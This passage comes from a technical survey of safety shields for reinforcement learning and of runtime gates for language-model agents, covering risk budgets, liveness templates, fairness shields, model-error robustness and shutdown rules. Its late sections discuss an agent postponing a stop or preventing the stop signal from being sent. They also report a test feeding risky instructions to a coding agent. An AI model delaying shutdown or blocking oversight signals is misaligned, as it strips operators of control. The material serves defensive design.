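A single limit on the probability of failure doesn't control how risk is spread across situations. Suppose one robot in the lift example takes the dangerous action with probability 0.3 on each floor. Another takes it with probability 0.6 on the first floor and never on the second. Both fail 30% of the time overall, but the second robot is more likely than not to fail once it reaches the first floor. A designer may want such situations to be rare, and may want a human to take over when they occur.

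Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express this by placing one probability bound inside another. The formula P≥q(G P≥0.6(G ¬unsafe)) requires that, with probability at least q, the agent always remains in situations from which it has at least a 60% chance of staying safe forever. With q = 0.6, the first robot complies because it does this with probability 0.7, while the second breaks the rule because its probability is only 0.5.

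*SC2*, a 2026 conference paper by Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, extends risk budgets to CPCTL, a fragment of PCTL. Each state now includes a separate probability for each temporal part of the formula and a record of which other parts must hold. The agent chooses these values for every possible next state, and the shield checks that they are consistent and achievable. CPCTL covers several limits at once, such as "fall with probability at most 0.05 and hit a person with probability at most 0.001". It doesn't cover rules that require something to happen eventually.

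The theorems guarantee that the agent follows the rule during and after training, and that the best policy in the extended MDP is the best of all policies that follow it. The theorems assume a known model, and the optimality theorem also assumes that the designer has computed exactly which combinations of values are achievable. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested SC2 on four tasks, including a Pac-Man game with more than 100,000 states in its safety model, using the formula above with q = 0.5 and q = 0.9. They relied on the theorems for compliance and reported only the reward earned during training. The experiments therefore show that the method can run on problems of this size, but they don't test the guarantee separately.

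## From 2025: enforcing liveness on a policy that is already trained

Suppose a company has trained the delivery robot to earn as much as possible, and under the finished policy the robot hardly ever goes to the charger. The company now wants the robot to obey "visit the charger again and again" without retraining it.

An ordinary shield would block the fast route, but it would never block a delivery by the slow route, because one more such delivery never puts the charger out of reach. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) proved in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* that a shield of this kind keeps liveness achievable from every state the agent visits but does not enforce it.

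*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". A gate that checks actions before they take effect can't enforce this rule while leaving every rule-abiding sequence of actions unchanged, as Ray requires. It can't undo a payment later, and blocking the payment would interfere with a program that was about to confirm it. A shield for liveness has to relax Ray's requirement and sometimes push an agent towards the charger when the agent would have gone there anyway.

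### Strategy templates

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, describe infinitely many winning strategies at once through three kinds of condition on the agent's moves:

- **Unsafe moves.** The agent must never make them.
- **Co-live moves.** The agent must eventually stop making them.
- **Live groups.** If the agent keeps returning to positions where moves in the group start, it must keep making moves from the group.

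For the charger rule, the fast route is unsafe, and the move from the hall to the charger forms a live group. A second live group contains the move from the office to the hall, which prevents the robot from waiting in the office forever. The algorithm finds the groups by working backwards from the charger, one layer of positions at a time. In the worst case, it takes no longer than standard algorithms take to find a single winning strategy.

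Every strategy that follows the template keeps the rule, whether it makes ten deliveries between charges or a million. Unlike the permissive strategies of Bernet and colleagues, a template doesn't have to limit the delay between charges, because its conditions apply to the whole infinite run rather than to the moves allowed at each point.

Templates still exclude some winning strategies. Suppose an agent at position a must keep visiting d. It can go there directly or go to b, where the environment either sends it to d or returns it to a. In one winning strategy, the agent tries b first and moves directly to d only after the environment has returned it to a. If the environment always sends it to d, the agent meets this requirement without ever making the direct move. But the template requires the agent to keep making the direct move, so it excludes this strategy.

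Templates are easy to combine. To add a rule, the designer computes its template and adds the conditions to the existing ones. Old and new conditions may conflict, for example if one rule requires the agent to keep making a move that another requires it to stop making. The algorithm then requires the agent to stop visiting the position where they conflict, and recomputes the templates. This can miss solutions, but in all 1,400 benchmark games it found every position from which the agent could win.

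### From a template to a shield

In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) turned templates into shields, called STARs, for trained policies. STARs need the probability that the policy gives each action at the current step and a map of the possible transitions, but not the transition probabilities or the rewards. The policy must give every available action a positive probability, which a designer can arrange by adding a little randomness.

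Two numbers control the shield, an enforcement parameter γ (unrelated to the discount factor) and a threshold θ. At each step the shield adjusts the policy's probabilities as follows:

1. Set the probability of every unsafe action to 0.
2. From each co-live action, subtract γ times the number of times the agent has already taken it. Treat negative results as 0.
3. To each action in a live group, add γ times the number of visits to the group's starting positions since the agent last took an action from the group.
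4. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
5. Set every probability that is no greater than θ to 0, and rescale again.

Suppose the robot must never enter the stairwell, must keep visiting the charger and must eventually stop waiting in the hall. It has waited in the hall 4 times so far, and it has been there 11 times since it last left for the charger. With γ = 0.05 and θ = 0.05, the shield makes these changes:

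| Action in the hall | Trained policy | After steps 1 to 3 | Rescaled | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route (unsafe) | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow route | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Wait (co-live) | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Charger (live) | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

If the robot goes to the charger, its count of visits to the hall returns to 0. The count for waiting never goes down.

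By the correctness theorem, the shielded policy follows the template and therefore keeps the rule from every state where the rule is winnable. The theorem holds for any positive γ, provided θ is small enough to leave at least one action. The agent can take a co-live action at most 1/γ times (20 here) before that action's probability is permanently 0. Each time the agent chooses another action over the live one, the live action becomes more likely, until the probability of every alternative falls to θ and the shield removes them. This takes at most (1/θ − 1)/γ visits (380 here). Without the threshold, the robot could ignore the charger forever, although with probability zero.

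The designer can choose between sure and almost-sure compliance. For sure compliance, the template treats random outcomes as an opponent's moves. For almost-sure compliance, STARs use a method from *Strategy Templates for Almost-Sure and Positive Winning of Stochastic Parity Games* (2024). A robot whose only charger is occupied at random half the time needs the almost-sure version.

An operator can change γ while the robot is running, for example to send it to the charger sooner. But the proof assumes a fixed γ. If the operator kept lowering γ fast enough, the charger's bonus would never build up, and the guarantee would fail.

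### How much reward the shield preserves

Anand and colleagues compare the shielded policy with the original policy. If the original policy was optimal, the shielded one can be near-optimal, but the shield doesn't improve a badly trained policy.

For discounted reward, the rule must be winnable from every state. Then, for any ε > 0, some choice of γ and θ keeps the loss of reward below ε. A small enough γ barely changes the early steps, which contribute nearly all of the discounted reward. The shield therefore preserves reward by postponing what the rule requires, as Wen and colleagues' near-optimal strategies did.

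The condition excludes environments with a stairwell, because the shield has to block the fast route from the start, however much reward it earns. The designer can work around this by training the policy behind a safety shield that keeps it in states where the rule is winnable. The theorem then compares the shielded policy with the policy trained this way, so it doesn't count the reward lost to the safety part of the rule.

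For long-run average reward, the agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. If the only charger is in the basement, from which the robot can't return, its average reward falls to 0 however small γ is. If the robot could keep the rule by settling in any of several regions, the shield couldn't pick the best one, because it has no information about rewards.

If both conditions hold, some values of γ and θ bring the average within ε of the original for any rule of the form "keep doing Y". For other parity objectives, the agent must also be able to reach a state with a more important even priority after every state with an odd priority.

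Anand and colleagues also measure interference, using a per-step cost proportional to the total variation distance between the original and shielded probabilities. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, so in the table above it is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.45)/2 = 0.45. If the template contains only live groups, suitable parameters bring the expected long-run average cost below any chosen ε.

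This bound can't cover co-live actions. The trained policy gives waiting a probability of 0.25, which the shield must eventually reduce to zero on every visit to the hall. After that, the distance is at least 0.25 on each visit, whatever γ is. A smaller γ lets the robot wait more often before this happens, but a finite delay doesn't affect a long-run average. The bound can't cover unsafe actions for the same reason, although the shield removes those from the start.

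### Experiments with STARs

The main experiments use FactoryBot, a set of 383 random grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells. In each grid, a robot had learned to maximise average reward before the requirement to keep visiting a target region was added. The target was far from the rewarding cells in 189 grids and close to them in 194. Anand and colleagues ran the shielded robot for 100,000 steps in each grid and compared it with a robot whose policy they had simply made more random.

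At similar levels of reward, the shielded robot visited the target much more often than the more random robot, which wandered over the whole grid and reached the target only by accident. Its visits stayed rare even with extra randomness. Raising γ increased the shielded robot's visits and lowered its reward, and both effects were stronger when the target was far away. The experiments don't include earlier shields for liveness, because the closest tool wasn't available.

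The conference version of *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) has the same method and two larger experiments. One uses Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents cook together, and the rule requires them to keep making a particular kind of soup. The games had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states, and computing the largest shields took about an hour. This experiment measured only computing time.

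The other experiment used LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft whose policy had learned to land safely but not necessarily on the landing pad. The spacecraft's state has eight continuous dimensions, too many to map exactly, so the shield used a 60-by-60 grid of positions. It modelled each control action as moving the craft by one cell, which isn't how the craft moves.

| Shield | Landings on the pad, out of 200 runs | Average steps to land on it |
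|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety only | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

The correctness theorem doesn't apply here because the map is wrong, and 13% of the runs did not end on the pad. The result suggests that the method can still be a useful heuristic when the guarantee doesn't hold.

### What the rule is worth when γ is small

In the settings covered by the average-reward theorem, a policy that gives every action positive probability satisfies the rule with probability one, even without a shield. If the trained robot goes to the charger on one in a million visits to the hall, it will charge infinitely often, but it will make about a million deliveries between charges. STARs can make compliance both certain and much more frequent.

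The table shows the size of this increase in frequency for a policy that takes the slow route almost every time, with θ set to one in a million. Without the charger rule, the best average reward is 0.3333.

| γ | Average deliveries between charges | Average reward | Guaranteed maximum between charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13 | 0.317 | 100 million |
| 0.0001 | 126 | 0.3316 | 10 billion |
| 0.000001 | 1,254 | 0.3332 | 1 trillion |

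When γ is 100 times smaller, the average wait is about ten times longer and the guaranteed maximum is 100 times longer. The robot usually waits far less than the maximum and loses little reward. But if its battery lasts for only 200 deliveries, a guaranteed maximum of 100 million deliveries is useless to the operator.

Raising θ lowers the maximum, but the threshold applies to the charger too. With γ = 0.0001 and θ = 0.01, the maximum is 990,000, but the robot can't go to the charger until it has made 102 deliveries. The worst case is even longer if the robot has to pass through several live groups to reach the charger, because it can be delayed at each one and the delays multiply.

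Anand and colleagues proved that, for sure compliance, suitable parameters make every run visit the required states at any chosen long-run frequency up to once every |Q| steps, where |Q| is the number of states. The 2025 version had allowed higher frequencies. There is no such theorem for almost-sure compliance, because the frequency also depends on the unknown transition probabilities. An operator who needs the robot to charge at least once every 200 deliveries should write that deadline into the rule and use an ordinary shield.

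### Social fairness over a fixed number of decisions

A deadline also makes it possible to guarantee fairness in the social sense. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) considers a program that accepts or rejects applicants one at a time. One of its rules, demographic parity, requires that after T decisions the acceptance rates of two groups differ by at most κ. The rule is finitary because the T-th decision always determines whether it was met.

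The shield receives each applicant's group, the program's recommendation and the cost of overruling it. It works backwards from the last decision, assigning a future cost of 0 to fair final outcomes and an infinite one to unfair outcomes. At every earlier point, it chooses the decision with the lowest total of immediate and expected future cost.

Suppose T = 2, κ = 0.1, each applicant is equally likely to come from group A or B, and overruling the program has a cost of 1. The program accepts everyone from A and 20% of those from B. The first applicant comes from A. If the shield accepts, it will have to overrule the program only if the second applicant comes from B and the program rejects them, so the expected cost is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the shield rejects, it incurs a cost of 1 immediately and an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 later, for a total of 1.1, so it accepts.

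The calculation depends only on how many people from each group have applied and been accepted, so it takes polynomial time. The shield guarantees fairness on every run at the lowest expected cost. If its estimate of who will apply is wrong, the cost may be higher than necessary, but the outcome is still fair.

Cano and colleagues tested the shields on four standard datasets, including records of bank customers and criminal defendants. Without a shield, the programs violated demographic parity in 44% of cases and equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates only among qualified people, in 65%. With a shield, they were always fair at the deadline. For κ = 0.1, the average loss of accuracy was at most 9% for demographic parity but reached 60% in one setting for equal opportunity.

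The guarantee is harder to extend to an endless series of periods. Suppose that 1 person from group A and 99 people from group B apply in the first period, and the program rejects them all. In the second period, 99 people from A and 1 from B apply, and the program accepts them all. Each period is fair by itself, but over both periods the program has accepted 99% of group A and 1% of group B.

A shield that takes earlier periods into account can prevent this if enough people from each group apply. With too few applicants, a single decision changes a group's acceptance rate so much that a fair outcome may be impossible, and the shield stops intervening. In tests over ten periods, every run with this shield had a fair outcome, although when fairness was measured by equal opportunity, the assumption of enough applicants held only about half the time.

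## By 2026: guarantees built on approximate or learned models

A fairness shield keeps its guarantee even if its estimate of who will apply is wrong, but most other shields are less robust to errors. The theorem about perfect safety filters assumes that the designer knows exactly which actions are safe. In practice, the designer has a simplified model, limited data or a trained neural network. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on which assumption fails.

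### A transition missing from the model

On the nine-cell floor, the robot passes through M2 on its way between the parcels at M1 and the office at M3. Suppose M2 slopes slightly, and on each visit the robot slides down to the wet cell B2 with probability 1 in 10,000. If the designer leaves this transition out of the model, the shield treats M2 as safe. The robot visits M2 twice per delivery, so it has an 82% chance of making 1,000 deliveries without a slide, and until it slides, its records look the same as they would on a level floor. The shield can raise an alarm when the robot lands on B2, because the model excludes that move, but by then no action is certain to prevent a fall.

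An extra transition in the model does less harm than a missing one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) proved that a shield for a "never" rule stays correct if the model contains every real transition, even if it also contains some that don't exist. For rules that also require the agent to reach a goal, the theorem needs a model with exactly the real transitions. If the model includes a lift that doesn't exist, the shield may let the robot into a room whose only exit is that lift.

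*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that every real transition has at least a minimum probability p_min, as some of the earlier learning methods do, to rule out transitions that never appear in the data. With p_min = 0.01, the slide from M2 breaks this assumption, and the samples the method requires would probably not reveal it.

Georgescu and colleagues write the assumptions about the environment into the specification, check them while the agent runs, and use a program that learns logical rules to repair the specification after a violation. When necessary, the repair also changes what the agent must achieve. This helps if the agent survives the violation, but not if the first sign that the model lacks a transition is a fall the agent can't survive.

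### Wrong labels and coarse abstractions

A shield also needs a correct translation from the real world into the states of its model. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) formally requires that every real transition, once translated, be one that the model allows. Otherwise, the safety proof does not apply to the environment.

If a camera system labels the top stair as ordinary floor, the robot can fall, just as a shielded drone can hit an obstacle that its vision system missed. The error may not appear in the logs, because a program that counts violations using the same labels will find none. Detecting it requires comparing the labels with independent evidence, such as a second sensor or a site inspection. Labelling every doubtful cell as dangerous is safer, but it can reduce reward, as any overly strict shield can.

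A coarse abstraction can preserve safety but reduce reward. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves safety for any abstraction that covers the real behaviour, but its proof of near-optimality also requires each history in the abstraction to correspond to only one real history. Suppose half of all parcels are urgent, and the robot earns a bonus of 10 for taking an urgent parcel by the fast route, which has a 1% risk of a fall. With a total risk limit of 0.5% for one trip, the best policy uses the fast route only for urgent parcels and earns an average bonus of 5. If the abstraction leaves out urgency, the shield must apply the same risk limit to both kinds of parcel. The robot can then take the fast route with probability at most 1/2 for either kind, and its average bonus falls to 2.5.

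### When the agent doesn't know where it is

An ordinary shield can't guarantee that an agent keeps a rule if the agent is wrong about its position, even with a perfect map. Carr and colleagues replace the position with a list of every state the agent could be in, which they call the belief support. After each action, a program updates the list by following all possible transitions from the listed states and removing any resulting state that doesn't fit the new observation. The shield allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, there is a single policy that keeps the rule from every state on the new list.

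Suppose the robot cannot tell whether it is in M2 or in T2, the cell above it. Moving down is safe from T2 but leads from M2 to B2, so the shield blocks it. If the wall stops the robot at the top, moving up puts it in T2 from either cell, and it then knows where it is.

The method requires only the possible transitions and observations, not their probabilities. But the number of possible lists grows exponentially, from 511 for nine cells to more than a trillion for 40. Carr and colleagues used a logic solver to find safe regions without listing every case. They computed each of their shields within a few minutes, including one for a task with 4,232 states.

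They tested the shields on six grid tasks. With one learning algorithm, an unshielded agent broke the rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while the shielded agent never did. When they switched the shield off after 1,000 episodes, the agent averaged 1,867 violations during training. Phasing the shield out gradually reduced this to 27, but the guarantee no longer held.

The extra caution usually did not reduce reward within the training time. In one maze, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it reached the goal after about 47. In another task the shield made little difference to reward. The "never" part of the guarantee is certain if the model is right. The "eventually" part also requires the agent to keep trying every allowed action, and it sets no deadline.

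Later work tries to keep the lists manageable. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) splits the model into smaller ones and computes a safe region for each. A planner then discards actions that may lead outside these regions, either before or during its simulation of the future. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) combines smaller shields that limit the length of the list. These methods still depend on the map. If a transition missing from the map takes the robot to a state that isn't on the list, the robot can detect the error only when an observation fits none of the listed states.

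### Looking only a limited number of steps ahead

Many shields save computation by checking risk over a limited number of future steps, but these checks do not limit the total risk over a longer run. Suppose each 20-step window has a 1% risk of a violation, and the shield accepts that risk. Over 100 successive windows with independent risks, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

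A short look-ahead window can also miss a danger that comes later. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) varied the look-ahead of a shield meant to keep the risk within each window to at most 5%. In the "crossroads" task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one where the danger comes later, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. In "gravity", the agent earns reward by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. The table shows the final policy's average reward and how often its episodes were unsafe.

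| Look-ahead (steps) | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57; 40.1% | 24.61; 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57; 40.1% | 22.16; 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57; 40.1% | 13.55; 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12; 0% | 8.27; 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12; 0% | 1.24; 1.5% |

At the crossroads, 75 steps of look-ahead were no better than 6, because both ended too early to rule out the dangerous road. In gravity, each increase in look-ahead improved safety somewhat but reduced reward.

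Lengthening the window doesn't solve the problem for an endless run, because the run still contains infinitely many windows. *RECREG* instead sets a separate limit εₜ for each step t, with the limits adding up to at most ε. The shield allows an action only if the risk of taking it and then following a backup policy is below εₜ. One suitable choice is εₜ = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²). With ε = 0.05, this allows a risk of 3% at the first step but only 0.0003% at the hundredth, so the agent has to become extremely cautious.

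The theorem bounds the total risk by ε if the backup policy's risk from the start is below ε. As stated, however, it doesn't account for risks that the backup policy cannot avoid. Suppose ε is 10%, spread evenly over ten steps. If every first move has a 9% risk, and the agent then takes nine avoidable risks of just under 1% each, the shield allows all nine and the total is nearly 17%. The per-step limits do keep the total within ε if the backup policy starts with no risk.

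*RECREG* also assumes that if an action is above its limit, this becomes apparent within a known number of steps, H*. In experiments with known probabilities, it earned more reward than the risk-budget method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues on all four tasks, for example 26.3 against 19.0 on a grid with bombs. Risk budgets preserve the best policy in theory, but they give the agent many more choices to learn.

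### How errors in a learned risk estimate add up

When the probabilities are unknown, the agent in *RECREG* can learn a model of them or estimate the risk directly. With a learned model, the guarantee is statistical, and the error in each action's outcome probabilities must be at most about εₜ/H*. For a limit of 1% and a horizon of 100 steps, that is 0.0001. The corresponding bound on visits to each state-action pair is about 100 million times the number of states, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the agent estimates the risk directly, *RECREG* guarantees only that its policy becomes safe in the limit.

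Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, had already bounded how much a wrong estimate can add to the agent's risk. Their method, SAILR, compares the estimated risk of a proposed action with that of a backup policy, and switches to the backup policy if the difference exceeds a threshold η. If η = 0 and the estimate is off by at most Δ, the agent's discounted risk can exceed the estimated risk of the backup policy by up to (1 + γ)Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 can add almost 0.2. The error bound for ProSh grows similarly.

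SAILR can also reduce the agent's reward, because the agent cannot learn what happens after an action that the method always blocks. If the best policy would trigger an intervention with a discounted probability of 10%, the bound allows a loss of up to 20 out of a maximum possible reward of 100 when γ = 0.99. To calculate both bounds, a designer needs two quantities that are usually unknown, the largest error in the estimate and how often the best policy would trigger an intervention.

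### Updating the shield during training

Brorholt and colleagues' shield is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities. It gives each probability an interval, which narrows as data come in, and evaluates actions using the least favourable values in the intervals. In the main version, the shield allows actions with at least a 95% chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps. If no action qualifies, it allows any action within one percentage point of the safest. This fallback means the agent can always act, but the 95% minimum no longer applies when it is used. The share of decisions that use the fallback is a useful warning sign, and it was high in most tasks until the first update, after 1,000 episodes.

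An overly cautious shield can also prevent the agent from collecting the data that would make the shield less cautious. To avoid this, the agent takes a random action 5% of the time, whether or not the shield allows it. With random actions limited to those the shield allowed, the agent failed to find better routes in two of the five tasks.

The guarantee is only empirical. The default intervals have no statistical guarantee. Another version uses PAC intervals, but the shield still ignores past risk and the random actions still bypass it. In an aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, averaged over 100 repetitions.

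The caution greatly reduced the reward in the gravity environment. An unshielded agent earned 30.35 but was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the agent was unsafe in 4.5% of episodes and earned 19.86. With the adaptive shield, it was unsafe in 4.0% but earned only 8.27, so not knowing the probabilities more than halved the reward.

### Building a shield from recorded data

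In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of earlier behaviour and cannot try new actions while learning. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) use such a record to build a shield in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible and which states are unsafe, and they use the record to estimate an interval for each transition probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, these intervals contain all the true probabilities. When they do, every action the shield allows leaves the agent able to reach its target safely with at least the required probability, provided that every state has such an action.

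This guarantee is statistical and covers only the future from each state. Like Brorholt and colleagues' shield, this one ignores past risk, so it doesn't limit the total risk over a run.

The shield is stricter when data are scarce. If an interval must be correct with probability 99.9%, 1,000 samples give a margin of about 6 percentage points. An action with an observed risk of 1% could then have a true risk as high as about 7%, so a shield with a 5% limit blocks it. Reducing the margin to 1 point takes about 38,000 samples.

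Galesloot and colleagues combined the shield with methods that improve an existing policy only where the record contains enough data. They tested it on four tasks, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. With small datasets, the shielded methods generally earned more reward than the unshielded ones. In Pacman, the largest task, the shielded methods' average over their worst ten runs was better than the unshielded methods' average over all runs. But on a frozen lake with holes, small datasets led to policies that stayed safe without reaching the goal, so their reward was barely above zero. With large datasets, the shield did not visibly reduce the reward.

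*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a stronger statistical guarantee by using risk budgets with the worst-case probabilities in the intervals. If the intervals are correct, the total risk stays within the limit. The experiments used two versions of each of three tasks, an overall confidence of 95%, and between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. Shields based on single best estimates received high rewards but often missed the required safety level with small and medium samples. The interval-based shields met it but received lower rewards, and sometimes there was too little data to build one. As the samples grew, their rewards approached those of a shield built with the true model. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to detect a small excess over the limit.

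### Shielding whole manoeuvres

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, estimate the safety of a whole manoeuvre, called an option, such as driving to the next intersection. A logic program gives the probability that each step is safe, and a neural network learns the expected product of these probabilities over the option. For example, an option with ten steps that are each 99% safe is about 90% safe.

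The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each option by the option's estimated safety, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the policy gives two options a probability of 1/2 each, and their estimated safety is 0.2 and 1. The dangerous option's probability falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 17%, so the agent can still choose it. The guarantee is therefore only empirical. The paper's theorem proves that, if options have a maximum length, repeating the safety calculation converges to a single correct value for each option, but it doesn't prove that the agent will be safe. Each estimate also covers only the time until the option ends, so it leaves out dangers beyond the next intersection.

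Ascari and colleagues tested the method on two simulated city maps with ten random seeds each, assuming correct rules and noise-free sensors. On the larger map, learning the safety estimates during training cut violations by 87% compared with the same agent without a shield. On the smaller map, where the car sometimes repeated its previous move, violations were 75% lower than with a shield that checked one step at a time. Training the safety network beforehand raised this reduction to 98%. The agent still learned a near-optimal policy on both maps, with no visible loss of reward.

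### What remains when an assumption fails

The table assumes that only one thing goes wrong at a time.

| Failed assumption | Visible symptom | What remains guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| The model contains every real transition | A move the model excludes, possibly too late to recover | A "never" rule, until the first such move |
| The model contains no false transitions | Unnecessary detours, or a goal the agent never reaches | "Never" rules, but not "eventually" rules |
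| The labels are correct | Often none, if the same labels count violations | The rule about the labels, not about the world |
| The abstraction is detailed enough | Lower reward, which is hard to notice without a comparison | Safety, if the abstraction covers all real behaviour |
| The agent knows its exact state | Sometimes an observation that doesn't fit | "Never" rules with a belief-support shield; nothing with an ordinary one |
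| The look-ahead is long enough | None until violations accumulate | At most a risk limit within each window |
| The exact probabilities are known | Wide intervals or frequent use of a fallback | A risk limit with the chosen confidence if the shield uses valid intervals and risk budgets; nothing with single best estimates |
| The learned risk estimate is accurate | More violations than predicted, if they are common enough to count | The estimated risk plus an error term that can be very large |

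## By 2026: rules for agents built on language models

A language model can act as an agent if a program executes the tool calls it writes, such as requests to issue a refund or run code. The program adds each result to the text the model works from. A designer can build a gate into the program to check every call before it takes effect.

Designing such a gate often takes less knowledge than designing a robot's shield. Suppose an online shop's agent must never issue a refund without a manager's approval. The gate keeps a log of approvals and refunds and checks each new call against it. It doesn't have to look ahead, because no series of permitted calls can force the agent to issue a refund. Schneider's monitors could already enforce rules of this kind in 2000. The designer needs to know more when a rule requires the agent to achieve something or concerns effects that the log doesn't show.

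### Common rules by class

| Rule | Class | What a gate can do | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay without approval | Safety | Block any payment that has no matching approval | Every way the agent can pay, and how to recognise a genuine approval |
| Answer every ticket | Liveness | Remind the agent, and refuse to let it finish while a ticket is open | What counts as an answer, and whether one is always possible |
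| Answer within a day | Finitary for one ticket, safety for an endless stream | Hand the ticket to a person before time runs out | The longest time a handover can take |
| Leak data in at most one task in a million | Probabilistic | Keep a risk budget, or block every call that might leak | An upper bound on the risk of each call |
| Stop when told, before the next call | Safety | Block every call after the stop signal | Everything the agent has set running, and whether stopping is safe |
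| Stop when told, eventually | Liveness | Set a deadline and enforce that instead | How long a stop can safely wait |

"Answer every ticket" is easier to handle if the agent's runs end, because "eventually" then means "before the run ends". If no run can exceed 200 calls, every rule about a run is finitary, so we will always find out whether the agent complied. The gate still can't make the agent comply, because even if it refuses to let the agent finish, the agent may reach its 200th call with a ticket open. An agent that works for months while new tickets keep arriving has no such end point.

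To enforce "answer within a day", the gate needs a clock and a fallback that can finish before the deadline. If passing a ticket to a person can take two hours, the gate must start the handover within 22 hours. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) proposes writing agent policies in metric first-order temporal logic, which can express time limits and refer to individual tickets or customers. MonPoly, an existing program, can check an agent's log against such policies.

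With testing alone, a designer would need to see about three million tasks without a leak to be 95% confident that an agent leaks data in at most one task in a million. Future tasks would also have to resemble the tested ones, and they may well not, because an attacker who finds a message that causes a leak will send it again.

### Stopping when told

In LTL, the first version of the shutdown rule, G(stop → F halted), requires the agent to halt at some point after a stop signal. The second, G(stop → X G ¬act), requires it to make no more tool calls from the next step on. Under the first formula, the agent can keep finishing tasks, and no finite log will show a violation. If finished tasks earn reward, a near-optimal policy may postpone the stop for a very long time, as in the game by Wen and colleagues. A designer who wants the agent to stop should therefore use the second formula or set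 a deadline.

A gate is unusually well suited to the second formula because the rule requires only blocking calls, which the gate can do whatever the model outputs. It couldn't enforce a rule that required the agent to act, such as by answering a customer. The gate must also control everything the agent has started. If a coding agent has scheduled a job for tomorrow, blocking its next call won't cancel the job.

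Both formulas apply only if the signal arrives, so an agent that prevents anyone from sending it complies with both. The designer needs a separate safety rule to protect the signal. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) suggest an alternative in which the operator approves a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless somebody has verified it again. The system may then act only while authorised, so a lost message causes a stop instead of preventing one. They also suggest AI hardware with a built-in time limit or a remote kill switch.

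Stopping can itself be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which needs a backup system that can bring it to a safe state if somebody disables the main controller. The main controller must never enter a state from which the backup couldn't recover, and checking this requires a model of the car. Nora Ammann, a co-author of that paper, describes such a design in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The check covers only about two steps ahead, and the backup takes over at the next step if the main controller would leave the recoverable states within that time.

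### Checking one action at a time

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language for writing rules with three main parts: a trigger, a check and an enforcement. A money transfer triggers one rule, which checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action or prompt the model to reconsider. The language has no temporal operators, so a rule about earlier events needs a custom check written in ordinary code.

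In the first test, a coding agent received 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk. It tried to run a program in 422 cases, but 58 of those programs didn't contain the flaw that the instruction asked for. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364 programs, or 91%. Most of the programs they missed could leak secrets through a side channel, a kind of risk for which the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs. Wang and colleagues had written the rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks, so the result may not carry over to risks that nobody has described.

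In a simulated home, the agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category without the rules and none with them. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with the rules. Some of that loss may come from rules that are too strict. One rule lets the agent pour liquid only onto objects on a list, so it also blocks harmless pouring onto objects missing from the list.

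Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. On tasks it had not seen, its rules caught 87% of the risky programs but only 71% of the dangerous household tasks.

### Checking the order of actions

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which has rules such as "before showing an order, identify the customer". The rule language includes the operators Before, After, Forall and Exists. The order rule requires an earlier call that looked up the customer's identity, and that identity must match the owner of the order being shown. Agent-C can query the shop's database to check the match.

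Agent-C translates the rules into logic and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of constraints on numbers, text and other data can all be true at once. Before each call takes effect, the solver checks whether the log would still satisfy every rule with that call added. If not, Agent-C makes the model try again, up to a limit. *VIGIL* (2026), which describes a similar system, explains that a solver can do this because a safety rule on a finite log expands into a finite formula about recorded events, whereas a solver can't directly decide arbitrary temporal formulas about endless runs.

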